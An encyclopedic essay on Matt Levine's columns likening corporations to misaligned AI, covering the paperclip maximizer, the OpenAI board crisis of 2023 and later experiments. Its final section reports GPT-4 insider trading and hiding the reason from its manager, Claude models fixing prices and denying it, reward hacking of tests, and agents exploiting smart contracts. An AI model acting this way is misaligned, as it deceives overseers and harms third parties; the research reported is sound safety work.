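# Matt Levine's comparison of corporations to misaligned AI

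## Levine's newsletter and the older comparison between companies and AI

Matt Levine is an American financial columnist who writes Money Stuff, a daily newsletter from Bloomberg Opinion. In it he has compared companies, and the executives and employees inside them, to misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues a goal other than the one its makers or users intended. Other writers had been making the comparison, mostly to criticize business, for more than a decade before the OpenAI crisis of 2023 led him to use it in his columns.

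Levine studied at Yale Law School and worked on mergers at the New York law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen and Katz. In 2007 he moved to Goldman Sachs, where his desk sold equity derivatives to companies. He left for the Wall Street blog Dealbreaker in 2011 and joined Bloomberg two years later, according to Harvard Magazine's *Matt Levine's Bloomberg Finance Column Makes Money Funny* (2025).

Money Stuff began around February 2015 and had some 500,000 readers by 2025, many of them traders, financiers and technology workers. A typical issue explains about five news items in plain language, with invented dialogue, footnotes and running jokes. Levine (2025), in *Nothing Is Securities Fraud?*, named two of the jokes: "everything is securities fraud" and "private markets are the new public markets". The first means that when something bad happens at a public company and its stock drops, shareholders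 will sue, saying that nobody told them about it. Levine (2026), in *Nobody Can Read the Prospectus*, added the usual defence, that the company did tell them, on page 73 of its annual report. The slogan exaggerates, but shareholders do file such lawsuits. Levine repeats these themes on purpose. In an interview with Olunkwa (2026), in *Matt Levine*, he accepted a reader's description of the method as "spaced repetition" and said that he tends not to advocate for any particular economic system. Most of the people who compared companies to AI before him were criticizing an economic system.

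### The paperclip maximizer

The standard illustration of misaligned AI comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, then asked what it would want.

Bostrom argued that a superintelligence could have any goal, because great ability does not bring human motives with it. It might have a single arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, which well-meaning programmers could give it by mistake. The machine would then tend to keep that goal and resist correction, because it would judge every option by the number of paperclips produced, and changing its goal would mean fewer paperclips. It would also be likely to overcome its opponents, since it could plan better than they could and invent technology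 they lacked. In Bostrom's example, the machine eventually turns the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories.

This happens without malice, because people have no weight in the ranking of outcomes and the matter they depend on has other uses. Later retellings usually add that people themselves become paperclips, which follows from the same reasoning. Milder versions of the problem arise without superintelligence wherever someone rewards a proxy target, a measurable stand-in for what they want. A bank that wants loyal customers, for example, might reward the number of accounts opened.

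### Companies as an existing case

By 2010 the science fiction writer Charles Stross had described the corporation as a "hive organism" that does not share human priorities, in a blog post summarized by Frase (2010) in *Marx's Theory of Alien Nation*. In *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) argued that large companies fit a standard AI textbook's definition of an agent, which is anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. He cited Apple's firing of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985 as evidence that a company is a separate agent from the people who run it. Kuipers thought the risk of a robot takeover was very small and wanted people to pay more attention to the artificial agents that already exist.

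Tim Maly's short 2013 essay on his site Quiet Babylon, *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, discussed a scenario in which people press a button whenever an AI answers correctly. The AI's goal is to get button presses, which is close to helping people but not the same, and once it has enough power it kills the people and arranges for faster pressing. Maly suggested that profit might be a similar goal. For a long time firms made money by improving their customers' lives, and then some grew strong enough to reshape the world to suit themselves. He granted that profit-seeking firms have added a great deal of value, and attached "about a million caveats". His version explains how a badly chosen goal could look harmless for generations, since the trouble appears only when a firm has an easier route to profit than pleasing customers.

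Ted Chiang, another science fiction writer, gave the comparison its best-known form in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang 2017), which BuzzFeed News published on December 18, 2017. The article begins with an example from Elon Musk that Levine later used too. Musk imagined an AI whose job is to pick strawberries. It redesigns itself to pick more of them and eventually covers the Earth's surface in strawberry fields, destroying civilization as a side effect.

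Chiang wrote that most people find this absurd, and asked why so many technologists believe it. He suggested that they do because the Silicon Valley companies they know already behave this way, pursuing growth single-mindedly and wanting to destroy every competitor. He thought superintelligence was so vague an idea that it could as easily mean a benevolent genie, or a mathematician proving theorems nobody else can follow. When technologists picture a conqueror instead, he argued, they are picturing "no-holds-barred capitalism".

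Chiang was also struck that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity never considers whether its plan is a good idea. He argued that companies also lack this ability to examine their own conduct, which psychologists call insight. The people in charge presumably have it, but under capitalism they get no reward for using it and learn to replace their own idea of "good" with whatever the market decides. He thought regulation should provide the missing check, but the internet was barely regulated. One of his examples was Uber, which steered drivers with bad credit into car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings. He found it ironic that people hoped to build "friendly" AI when nobody had aligned the goals of Facebook and Amazon with the public good.

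Chiang thought the worried billionaires were probably sincere, and he rejected the idea that their warnings were a ploy to distract the public. He thought their fear reflected an inability to see moderation as a virtue, and that they had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". He proposed that companies acquire insight and change how they practise capitalism without abandoning it.

### Alexander's reply

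Chiang argues in the essay that companies chase growth as blindly as the strawberry machine, and that the machine is a fantasy drawn from business life. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, accepted most of what Chiang said about companies but attacked what he said about AI. In his January 2018 reply on Slate Star Codex, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, he classed both companies and future superintelligences as optimizers. An optimizer is anything that steers towards outcomes scoring high on some measure, whether a program, a company or evolution. Evolution favours reproductive fitness and capitalism favours money, and neither gives any weight to anything else people care about.

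Alexander pointed out that Facebook's employees know users enjoy meeting their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. A superintelligence could likewise understand human values without being motivated by them, which resolves the puzzle about insight. Bostrom's argument about fixed goals leads to the same conclusion, because if the strawberry machine evaluated its plan, it would judge the plan by how many strawberries it would yield.

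Alexander mainly objected to treating a resemblance as a disproof. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, he wrote, and nobody concludes from this that they will never exist. In response to the charge of projection, he said he had seen therapists dismiss a patient's fear that her husband hated their children as a projection of her own hidden hatred, and then learn that the husband was abusing them. Anyone can find resemblances between a belief and the people who hold it. Bostrom, at Oxford, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had also worked out the worry about AI before the technology industry took an interest, so it did not start with Silicon Valley's billionaires. Bostrom's paperclip paper is fourteen years older than Chiang's essay.

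Alexander's reply succeeds against the charge of projection. The origin of a fear does not settle whether the danger is real, and if companies already show that an optimizer can disregard human values, a misaligned AI should be easier to believe in. But Alexander did not address Chiang's one direct argument about AI, that a superintelligence could just as well be a genie or a mathematician. Commenters on his blog did. One wrote that a machine whose only goal was to prove theorems might still use the atoms in human bodies to build a larger brain, and another pointed out that a harmless AI in one laboratory does not prevent a dangerous one elsewhere.

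Several commenters also complained that Chiang's real subject was capitalism. That is true of most of the essay, but he did write that sincere fears do not "reflect a real threat", so it was fair for Alexander to respond. Chiang's point about companies still stands. Boing Boing (2017) reported that Stross called companies "slow AIs" in a talk in Leipzig that same December. Stross used their history as a guide to where AI might go, and his argument did not depend on dismissing the fear of AI.

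### Differences between companies and AI systems

Bostrom had ruled out companies as superintelligences in the paper that introduced the paperclip example. He wrote that they are not integrated enough to count as a single intellect and that in many fields they do worse than one person.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, tried to estimate the gap in *Why Not Just Think of AGI Like a Corporation*. He simulated a team in which everyone proposes an idea and the team keeps the best. One person's ideas average 100 points. By his figures, the best idea averages about 125 points with a hundred people and about 135 with a thousand. (With the standard deviation of 20 that he states, these averages should be higher, roughly 150 and 165, but the gains flatten in the same way.) Even this simulation overstates what a real company can do, because colleagues tend to have the same ideas and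 somebody has to recognize the best one. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a winning move that an expert commentator took for a mistake, and a company playing Go would have rejected that move.

Companies and AI also differ in speed. A company can do a huge amount of work in a year by dividing it among thousands of people, but any single decision still depends on people thinking at human speed. Miles considered this a large part of why companies can be controlled, since even governments sometimes move fast enough to deal with them.

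The people inside a company also want things other than its profit. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, notes that even tobacco companies consist entirely of humans who would object to being turned into paperclips. An executive may pass up a profitable crime because the executive would go to prison while the shareholders kept most of the gain. Each company is also surrounded by rivals, trading partners, voters and governments, all made up of people at least as clever as its staff. A paperclip maximizer with a long enough lead would face nobody as powerful as itself.

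Companies can also go bankrupt, rivals can buy them, and shareholders can vote to dissolve them or change what they do, whereas Bostrom's machine resists any change to its goal. The contrast is weaker for the largest firms. Kuipers observed that competition selects for companies that are good at surviving, that a company has no natural lifespan, and that rich ones influence the laws meant to restrain them.

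Human staffing is not guaranteed either. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on legal personality, still treats it as basic, describing companies as groups of humans whose decisions lead back to human agents and shareholders. But *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes an "Algorithmic Corporation", a legal entity that humans would own and AI systems would run without continuous human oversight. An owner would still answer for the company, but it would have no human employees who might refuse an order.

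### The duty to shareholders

The comparison also assumes that a company has the fixed goal of making a profit, just as the paperclip maximizer has the fixed goal of making paperclips. American law only partly supports this assumption. Company law in the United States is mainly set by the states, and Delaware's matters most because so many large companies incorporate there.

Some rulings do sound like an instruction to maximize. In *Dodge v. Ford* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court held that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge found that the founders of the classified-ads site Craigslist had breached their duty to a shareholder, eBay, by protecting the company's culture at the expense of its value. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company serve the stockholders, who own whatever remains after everyone else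 has been paid. Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) quotes a description of other groups as "considered only instrumentally to advance that end", much as a paperclip maximizer would regard useful humans.

A shareholder of Meta, the owner of Facebook, asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to widen the duty of the company's directors. He argued that because most of Meta's investors own shares in many companies, its directors should weigh the harm Meta does to the whole economy. Laster (2024) dismissed the case, *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, holding that directors owe their duty to stockholders as investors in that one company. The judge acknowledged that a firm can profit by polluting if no law makes it pay for the damage. He listed the usual remedies, including regulation and taxes, which come from outside the firm.

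In daily business the duty is much looser than this suggests. Courts presume that directors act in the company's interest, and directors can defend spending on workers or the environment as good for shareholders in the long run. Kuipers concluded that an ongoing company may lawfully consider other people's interests on those terms. The US Supreme Court went further in *Hobby Lobby* (2014), where Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the law does not make companies "pursue profit at the expense of everything else". But that court seldom deals with company law, and according to Business Law Today's *Corporate Law After Hobby Lobby*, it had never before addressed what companies are for.

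Founders can also write a different goal into the company's charter. In *Delaware Chancery Weighs In on Maximizing Shareholder Value* (2024), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the legal scholar J S Liptrap reads recent Delaware opinions as making shareholder value a default that a charter can replace. He notes, however, that the judge's remarks were not needed to decide the cases and so do not bind other courts. Directors of an ordinary company lose most of their latitude when control of it is for sale, because the *Revlon* ruling of 1986 then requires them to seek the best price for shareholders.

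So the law lets a company be much less single-minded than a paperclip maximizer. Much of the pressure to pursue profit comes from shareholders who can replace the board and from executives' pay. The Meta plaintiff, for example, complained that large stock grants rewarded managers for raising the value of Meta alone.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a public purpose stated in its charter. Section 365 of the Delaware Code requires its directors to balance that purpose with stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company materially affects. In July 2026 the Court of Chancery held for the first time that this requirement displaces the *Revlon* duty to seek the best price, as the law firm Cooley reported in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC* (2026).

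The directors owe no duty to the members of the public whom the company promises to benefit. Under the section reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title*, only stockholders can sue over the balance, and they need at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

A nonprofit has no shareholders and may not distribute its profits to owners. Its directors have a duty to its stated mission, and no investor can vote them out for turning down money.

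## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023 in Levine's columns

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, put a nonprofit board in charge of a very large business. Its founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 and hoped to raise $1 billion. As Casey Newton recounted in Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, they learned within four years that even $1 billion would not pay for training large AI models, so they added a "capped-profit" subsidiary that could take investors' money. Each investor's return had a ceiling, and any profit above it went to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the whole structure and could fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. "The board can fire me. I think that's important," Altman said in the summer of 2023, in an interview that Fortune (2023) recalled. On November 10, Brad Smith, the president of OpenAI's largest investor, Microsoft, asked a Paris audience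 whether they had more confidence in technology from a nonprofit or from a company entirely controlled by one person. The Economist, in *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, took this as praise for OpenAI and a dig at Meta.

A week later, on Friday, November 17, the board fired Altman in a video call, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. According to the New Statesman (2023), the directors removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from the board less than half an hour later and gave Microsoft no advance notice. Brockman then quit. Altman spent the weekend negotiating to return, but the talks failed and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Before markets opened on Monday, as Fortune (2023) reported, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to run an AI research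 group. The same day, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it too, although he was one of the directors who had fired Altman. By November 22 Altman was chief executive again, under a new board made up of the software executive Bret Taylor, the economist Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat.

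### Who controls OpenAI?

Levine published *Who Controls OpenAI?* on Monday, November 20, when Altman seemed to be on his way to Microsoft. In a passage that Tynan quoted in *The future of AI is the revenge of Clippy*, Levine wrote that the board had "apparently" thought Altman was selling products too aggressively and worried that this raised the risk of a rogue AI that would "you know, murder or enslave humanity". Levine was guessing at the board's motive, and OpenAI's executives were already contradicting his guess.

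A reader commenting on the blog Kottke described the first of the column's two diagrams as a standard corporate organization chart and the second as an annotated chart that made the actual relationship clear. Formally, the nonprofit was in charge. The subsidiary's operating agreement, which Ben Thompson quoted in Stratechery's *OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain*, put the duty to the mission ahead of any obligation to generate a profit and warned that the company might never make one. Investors had no formal say in who ran the company. But OpenAI relied on Microsoft for money and the computers that ran its models, so a board that drove Microsoft away would have had little left to control.

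Levine then imagined what would happen if everyone followed the documents. In the ending, which Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog, the investors "wailed and gnashed their teeth" but had no legal recourse, because they had agreed to the terms. The board wrote them a check for their capped return and said "bye". OpenAI's superintelligence solved all of humanity's problems, until nobody needed any Microsoft products, and "capitalism came to an end".

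The story is a joke, but the contracts did provide for something like it. OpenAI's founders had tried to limit the company's pursuit of profit by capping investors' returns. The company would make money for its investors up to a fixed amount, and then work for somebody else. A paperclip maximizer has no such limit, and neither does the growth-obsessed company in Chiang's essay. The weekend's events suggested that the people who stood to lose money would resist if the directors used their powers.

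Near the end of the column, Levine quotes the opening of Chiang's 2017 essay, which gives Musk's example of the strawberry-picking AI. Mike Loukides, responding on the website of the publisher O'Reilly, mistakenly attributed the passage to Levine. Chiang had compared the imaginary machine to companies such as Uber and Facebook, which were not trying to build one. Levine's column applied the comparison to OpenAI, which was trying to build a superintelligence, so the company that might behave like the strawberry machine could also be the one to build it.

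### A mission with a condition

The next day, in *OpenAI: Nonprofit governance*, Levine considered OpenAI as a charity with an ordinary charity's problems rather than as an $86 billion startup. A nonprofit's staff often care more about its mission than its directors do, since the staff work on it all day and the directors attend occasional meetings. But the staff also have rent to pay, and a charity that feeds the homeless may have to choose between spending its next dollar on food or on salaries. Levine called this a standard story of agency costs, the losses that arise when people hired to serve someone else's interests serve their own, and said that managing those costs is the board's job.

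At OpenAI the staff and the board could also disagree about the mission itself. Levine paraphrased it as being first to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks), "but only if we can do it safely". Researchers talented and driven enough to build it first will probably be more enthusiastic about AI than this mission calls for. Researchers who are very nervous about AI would fit the mission better, but they probably won't be first. So the board hires the enthusiasts and monitors them. The enthusiasts see the directors as outsiders who don't understand the work and keep telling them to slow down.

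The gap is much like the one in Maly's story of the AI that wants button presses. The staff's goal is very close to the organization's mission, and the difference may not matter for years. It matters if the AI turns out to be dangerous, because the mission then requires the staff to stop.

The employees' letter accused the directors of telling OpenAI's leaders that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Levine's response was "Yes!" He argued that an organization whose purpose is to build AGI only if it is safe should be prepared to delete the code and burn down the building if it is unsafe. The board has to make that decision, in his view, because the staff are there to do the work and will be too conflicted to destroy it.

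Levine was defending the principle that the directors could wreck the company if its AI was unsafe, and he allowed that they might be wrong about the facts. They never publicly said that OpenAI had built anything unsafe. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told employees on the Saturday that the decision was not a response to the company's safety practices, and Shear later denied that it came from any specific disagreement on safety.

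Levine wrote that the staff "know what they're talking about but also kinda like building AI", and he guessed that he would bet on them being right over a board of more sceptical outsiders. He also doubted that destroying OpenAI would achieve much, because competitors would gladly hire its researchers and carry on. On the question of power, he noted that a nonprofit can usually replace its directors if they all quit, but is in trouble if all its staff do.

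The staff had an unusual amount of money at stake for employees of a charity. Some earned millions of dollars a year, and they owned shares in the subsidiary that they would soon be able to sell at the $86 billion valuation. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, an article from a Columbia law blog, put more weight on this than Levine did. It argued that the letter might have meant more if the signatories had not stood to cash in, and that the directors were acting responsibly if they fired Altman after judging whether he was advancing the nonprofit's purposes. Levine's bet is still reasonable as a view of who understood the technology, but weaker on whose judgment to trust, since he had just explained why the staff would be poor judges of whether to stop.

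### Altman as a misaligned AI

By the following week, many people no longer believed that the firing was about safety. The journalist Ezra Klein said on his podcast that he had resisted this conclusion until people on both sides persuaded him (transcribed in the blog post *The OpenAI Affair and the Nature of Business*, 2023). In his November 29 column, *The Robots Will Insider Trade*, Levine (2023) quoted Klein on the board's motives and disagreed. He thought the fight was about AI safety, though only metaphorically.

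Levine apologized for having made the joke before and said that "events keep sharpening it". In his telling, the directors saw in Altman someone "smarter than us" who could beat them in a fight. Altman had done nothing wrong so far, but they could not be sure what he would do as his capabilities grew. They could not fully control him and had no model of how his mind worked, so they had to shut him down before he became too powerful. Levine pointed out that this is exactly the worry about misaligned AI. He added that people who manage both powerful AIs and Sam Altman all day might confuse the two, and wrote, "Maybe Sam Altman will turn the old board members into paper clips."

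Chiang described the firm as the misaligned optimizer, whereas in Levine's joke the chief executive is the machine and the board is the worried programmer. The joke is about the directors' state of mind, not about what Altman wanted.

Later accounts from the directors' side contradict one line of it, because the directors did think that Altman had done something wrong. In *OpenAI #16*, a 2026 commentary on an investigation by The New Yorker, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that Sutskever had assembled seventy pages of Slack messages to show why Altman and Brockman should not run the company, and was afraid enough of Altman to send them as disappearing messages. One of Sutskever's memos opened with a list of Altman's alleged habits, starting with "Lying". Helen Toner, who lost her board seat in the crisis, said in May 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board, including about the release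 of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said that two executives had described "psychological abuse" by him and had shown the directors screenshots.

A person familiar with Altman's perspective said he had been "ham-fisted" in trying to get Toner off the board but had not tried to manipulate the other directors. A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded in March 2024 that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI did not publish a full report.

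Nathan Labenz, an outsider, tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, looking for ways to make it misbehave. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, he described finding that the board had not tried GPT-4 and did not know how easily users could get around the model's restrictions.

If Toner's account is right, Levine's joke is closer to the truth than he made it sound, and Klein's distinction between a fight about safety and a fight about honesty is hard to maintain. The directors were supposed to stop the company if its AI became dangerous. They depended on Altman and his managers to tell them whether it was, and they had come to think that he was misleading them. Even without disagreeing with him about any particular product, they could conclude that they were no longer able to do their job. People who worry about misaligned AI have the same problem when their only evidence that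 a system is safe comes from the system itself.

### The investors' practical veto

In the same column, Levine predicted that the new board would behave differently from the old one, although he expected that it would also have no investor representatives. The Information, a technology news site, had reported that it would remain fairly nonprofit-minded. The old directors had been unpredictable to investors, Levine thought, and when they talked about allowing the company to be destroyed they "almost meant it". The new directors would know that if they were too devoted to the nonprofit mission, the company would "vanish in a puff of smoke". He concluded that investors do not need a board seat "if they have a practical veto over the board's biggest ...", and he thought the previous two weeks suggested that they had one.

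This veto came from what everyone had learned in November about what would happen if the board defied the investors and the staff, not from any legal document. The directors could take that into account without being threatened again. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about existential risk, drew a similar lesson about Altman's assurance that the board could fire him. "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad," he said in *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023).

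The Economist's *Non-profit motives* agreed with Levine that the new directors would probably be more attuned to investors. It added that without deeper reforms they would have the same unchecked powers as their predecessors, including the power to add or remove directors by majority vote. The veto therefore depended on the directors' fear of a repeat. Microsoft soon joined the new board as a nonvoting member, which gave investors slightly more than Levine had expected. The campaign group Public Citizen asked California's attorney general to investigate whether the nonprofit was acting under the effective control of its own for-profit subsidiary, and whether he should seek to dissolve it.

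### Money or a mishandled firing

Many commentators concluded that money had decided the outcome. *OpenAI was never going to save us from the robot apocalypse* (2023), a New York Magazine piece, said that "OpenAI's board fought the money, and the money won." The journalist Charlie Warzel wrote that "the money always wins" and pointed out that Microsoft came out well either way, because it would keep its access to OpenAI's technology if Altman went back and would have his team if he did not. Much of Microsoft's investment was reportedly computing power, which gave it leverage because OpenAI could not operate without it. Other investors also pressed for Altman's return. His firing had endangered a share sale that was about to make many employees rich, and the sale went ahead once he was back. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, likewise attributed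 his reinstatement to Microsoft and a workforce that OpenAI could not replace.

There is also a good case that this board lost because it acted badly. It surprised its largest investor and then hardly explained itself, even to employees whose support it needed. Each official statement ruled out another possible reason for the firing, and Newton observed that together they all but exonerated Altman. He wrote that the directors' silence made Altman the hero of the story. Senior managers had complained to the directors about Altman, so the directors expected more support from the executives than they got, and Sutskever changed his mind within three days. A commenter on Kottke's blog complained that the story of cautious directors against money was too satisfying, and that the real story was the incompetence of people who saw themselves as guardians of humanity.

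These two explanations are hard to separate. The directors moved fast and in secret partly because they thought Altman would outmaneuver them if he had warning. In Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet*, Newton suggested that this speed may have let them fire him before he could stop it, but also created the conditions for his return. The fear in Levine's joke therefore helps explain the mistakes, and it turned out to be justified. Altman ran what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" from his house, and his phone records showed more than twelve hours of calls a day.

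Newton doubted that a full explanation on the first day would have saved the board, because ChatGPT's success had made the nonprofit an afterthought to most of the staff and Altman was popular with them. But Newton was writing before the directors' evidence came out, and some employees might have found seventy pages of complaints harder to dismiss than a phrase about candour. The employees who signed the letter had money at stake, but they may also have been loyal to Altman or angry at directors who would not tell them anything. Altman held no equity in the company, so his fight to return was not simply a defence of his financial interests.

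Money made the board's mistakes very hard to survive. A small charity whose directors fired a popular manager without explanation might also face a staff revolt, but no company worth trillions of dollars would offer to hire the manager by Monday morning and take the staff too. The episode does not show that money always wins, because a careful board with a clear case might not have lost.

The investors did not get everything they wanted, either. Newton reported that Altman's team had at first wanted every director to resign. By holding out for a few days, the board kept D'Angelo as a director, gave the departing directors some say over the new members and secured the independent investigation. The deal did not return Altman and Brockman to the board, though Altman rejoined it in March 2024, after the investigation ended.

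The strawberry passage reminded Loukides of a drive through Silicon Valley with a friend, who pointed at a parking lot and said it had been his father's strawberry farm. The father lost the farm when the US government interned him with other Japanese Americans during the Second World War. A real estate investor ended up with the land, and the father later killed himself. Loukides concluded that fears of AI are really fears that it will behave as badly as people already have. He thought the real trouble was neither money nor governance, and that the remedy was to find better humans than Elon Musk and, he feared, Sam Altman.

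His example does not fit Chiang's account of companies very well, since the harm began with a government acting out of wartime suspicion and the investor profited afterwards. It is a fair reminder that people do terrible things without a profit target, but as advice about OpenAI it leaves out the difficulty Levine had been writing about, which was that the directors had decided they needed a better human in charge and could not keep one there for a week.

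## Levine's jokes about AI doom and financial crime, 2023 to 2026

The column in which Levine joked about Altman as a misaligned AI began with an experiment on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave GPT-4 the job of an autonomous stock trader at a simulated firm.

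The researchers made the job stressful. The model's manager wrote that the company was doing badly and needed a better quarter, the model's searches for promising trades failed, and a colleague forecast a falling market. Then the model received an inside tip about an unannounced merger. It knew that management disapproved of insider trading, but it made the trade anyway and consistently hid the real reason from its manager. Nobody had told it to break the rule or to lie, and OpenAI had trained it to be helpful, harmless and honest. Hogg (2023) reports in *An AI bot performed insider trading and deceived its users* that the model judged the risk worth taking to help the company.

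GPT-4 is now several generations old, but newer models have behaved similarly in business simulations. Andon Labs, another AI safety company, has models run competing vending machines. In one test, as Futurism reported, Anthropic's Claude formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also steered its rivals to expensive suppliers and denied this several simulated months later. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later round with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which could email each other under pseudonyms. They began coordinating prices once they learned that their machines would share a busy street in San Francisco. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Price-fixing is a crime when human competitors do it. A model might behave differently with real customers, however.

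Levine called the insider trading "a very human form of AI misalignment". He pointed out that some people at SAC Capital, a hedge fund with a famous insider trading scandal, had also given in to such pressure. He thought the model was a rather crude criminal, and that a subtle, all-knowing AI would surely "shadow trade", which means using a tip about one company to buy shares in a similar one, where regulators are less likely to look.

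Then he imagined that AI misalignment never got any worse than this. People would build computers infinitely smarter than themselves, and the computers would decide to insider trade. They would get extremely rich, buy yachts and never bother to enslave anyone. Levine wrote that an all-powerful being might choose "some light securities fraud" as its form of evil.

Apollo found white-collar crime because it had tested for it, so the experiment cannot show whether AI would stop at fraud. As Levine pointed out, it is hard to simulate, realistically and safely, a situation in which a model might murder you, but relatively easy to program a trading game with a tempting tip in it.

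### Wells Fargo and proxy targets

Later in the same column, Levine said the insider trading AI was much like bank employees under pressure. In the most common kind of bank scandal, he explained, a bank pays its employees to make money and puts them under a lot of pressure to do it, but making money is hard. So the employees take risks that are bad for the bank, or they cheat customers. Sometimes they just falsely write in their daily reports that they made a lot of money.

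He thought some other scandals were a bit different, because they started with a proxy target. Wells Fargo, a large American bank, believed that customers who used more of its products would be more loyal and bring in more revenue, so it rewarded its bankers for selling them extra products. This was difficult, and it was easier to sign customers up for a credit card or a checking account without asking them, so the bankers opened millions of fake accounts. A few of these made the bank a little money, but most customers never used them, and Wells Fargo got in a lot of trouble.

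The same thing can happen when no money is at stake. Wells Fargo wanted a more diverse staff and told managers to interview a woman or a person of colour for open positions, so some managers held interviews for jobs they had already filled. American banks must ask mortgage applicants about their race and gender to help the government detect discrimination, but applicants may decline to answer. A loan officer can save time by recording that everybody declined. Levine called this sloppy, since someone will eventually notice a refusal rate of 100 percent, and a cleverer cheat would report a more believable number.

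The Wells Fargo story fits the training of AI quite well, though Levine did not apply it that way. Suppose a developer wants a model that writes working software. Nobody has time to read millions of attempts, so the developer runs each one through automatic tests and rewards the model when the tests pass. Training makes whatever earned the reward more likely. If the model can pass by writing code that detects the test and prints the expected answer, training will strengthen that habit along with the useful ones. The developer then has programs that pass their tests but do not work, much as Wells Fargo had accounts that nobody used.

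The comparison is weaker on motives. Wells Fargo bankers opened fake accounts to keep their salaries, so the bank could remove the temptation by dropping the sales targets. A reward in training changes the model itself, so the habit of gaming tests may remain after training ends. The bankers also knew they were deceiving customers, and any of them could have reported it. A model that has learned to game its tests may have no competing motive to serve the customer well.

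Apollo's experiment does not quite match either kind of scandal. GPT-4 received no bonus for its trades, and the researchers were not training it. It was only given messages describing a stressful situation. It may have learned from human writing what traders do under pressure and done the same, which would be a more direct link to human misconduct than Levine's joke requires.

### Asking a superintelligence for money

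By 2025 AI companies were raising enormous sums, and Levine's jokes turned to what their investors were paying for. In *The Perfect AI Startup*, his column of September 29, Levine (2025) described running a big AI lab as "burning a lot of investor cash to build God". He added that this would be valuable if it succeeded, and that the lab's other source of value was its researchers, each worth at least $10 million on the job market.

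The best-known version of the joke comes from something Altman said in 2019, when OpenAI had no revenue and no plans to make any. ARPU's *The Business Model of God* quotes him as saying of how it might earn some, "The honest answer is we have no idea." He said that OpenAI had made a "soft promise" to investors that it would build a generally intelligent system and then, basically, ask it how to make money. Levine (2025) summed this up on December 1 in *OpenAI Will Own Some Users* as "We will create God and then ask it for money." That October, when OpenAI was apparently getting into advertising, shopping links and pornography, he had joked that a language model trained on the internet would come up with such a plan.

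The next day, Levine (2025) gave a better answer in *AI Can Steal Crypto Now*. In a science fiction novel, he wrote, the superintelligence would tell its makers to "steal everyone's crypto". An AI trying to run an ordinary business would be hampered by not being a legal person, but to steal cryptocurrency it only has to move the money from one blockchain address to another. Much of that money sits in smart contracts, programs that hold and pay out funds automatically. People make mistakes when they write these programs, and a patient computer would be ideal for finding the mistakes. Some crypto enthusiasts even hold that "code is law", so anyone who finds a way to extract the money is entitled to it.

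Levine was writing about SCONE-bench, a test of whether AI agents can exploit flaws in smart contracts. Anthropic's *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits* (2025) reports that, in simulation, three models together produced attacks worth up to $4.6 million on contracts that real thieves had robbed after March 2025. Two of the models also found flaws in contracts with no known weaknesses. Attacks on those flaws were worth $3,694, and GPT-5 produced them for $3,476 in computing costs.

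The $218 profit delighted Levine, who wrote that the AI had thought just deeply enough to steal more than its thinking cost. He also concluded, in earnest, that a more expensive effort could probably find more. The value of the attacks that leading models could carry out had doubled about every 1.3 months over the previous year, although Anthropic expected this to level off.

The crypto joke describes a different failure from the insider trading one. In the insider trading case, GPT-4 broke a rule that its employer had set. In the crypto joke, investors ask an AI for money and it robs strangers to get it. The AI has done what they asked, and the fault is in the request, which left out everything else they cared about. This is much closer to the paperclip maximizer. The researchers had told the agents in SCONE-bench to look for exploits, so those agents were not misaligned in either way. The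 test measured what the models could do, and Levine wrote that Anthropic "did not actually build an AI that steals crypto".

### AI agents and the law in 2026

In *Musk Mars Merger, Maybe* (2026), his column of February 2, Levine combined two of his running themes, the idea that everything is securities fraud and the question of whether "some weird wrinkle of the legal and financial system" might stop AI from enslaving humanity. His examples of such wrinkles included insurance requirements, copyright law and the American ban on trading onion futures. In the column, he asked whether securities fraud could be the wrinkle.

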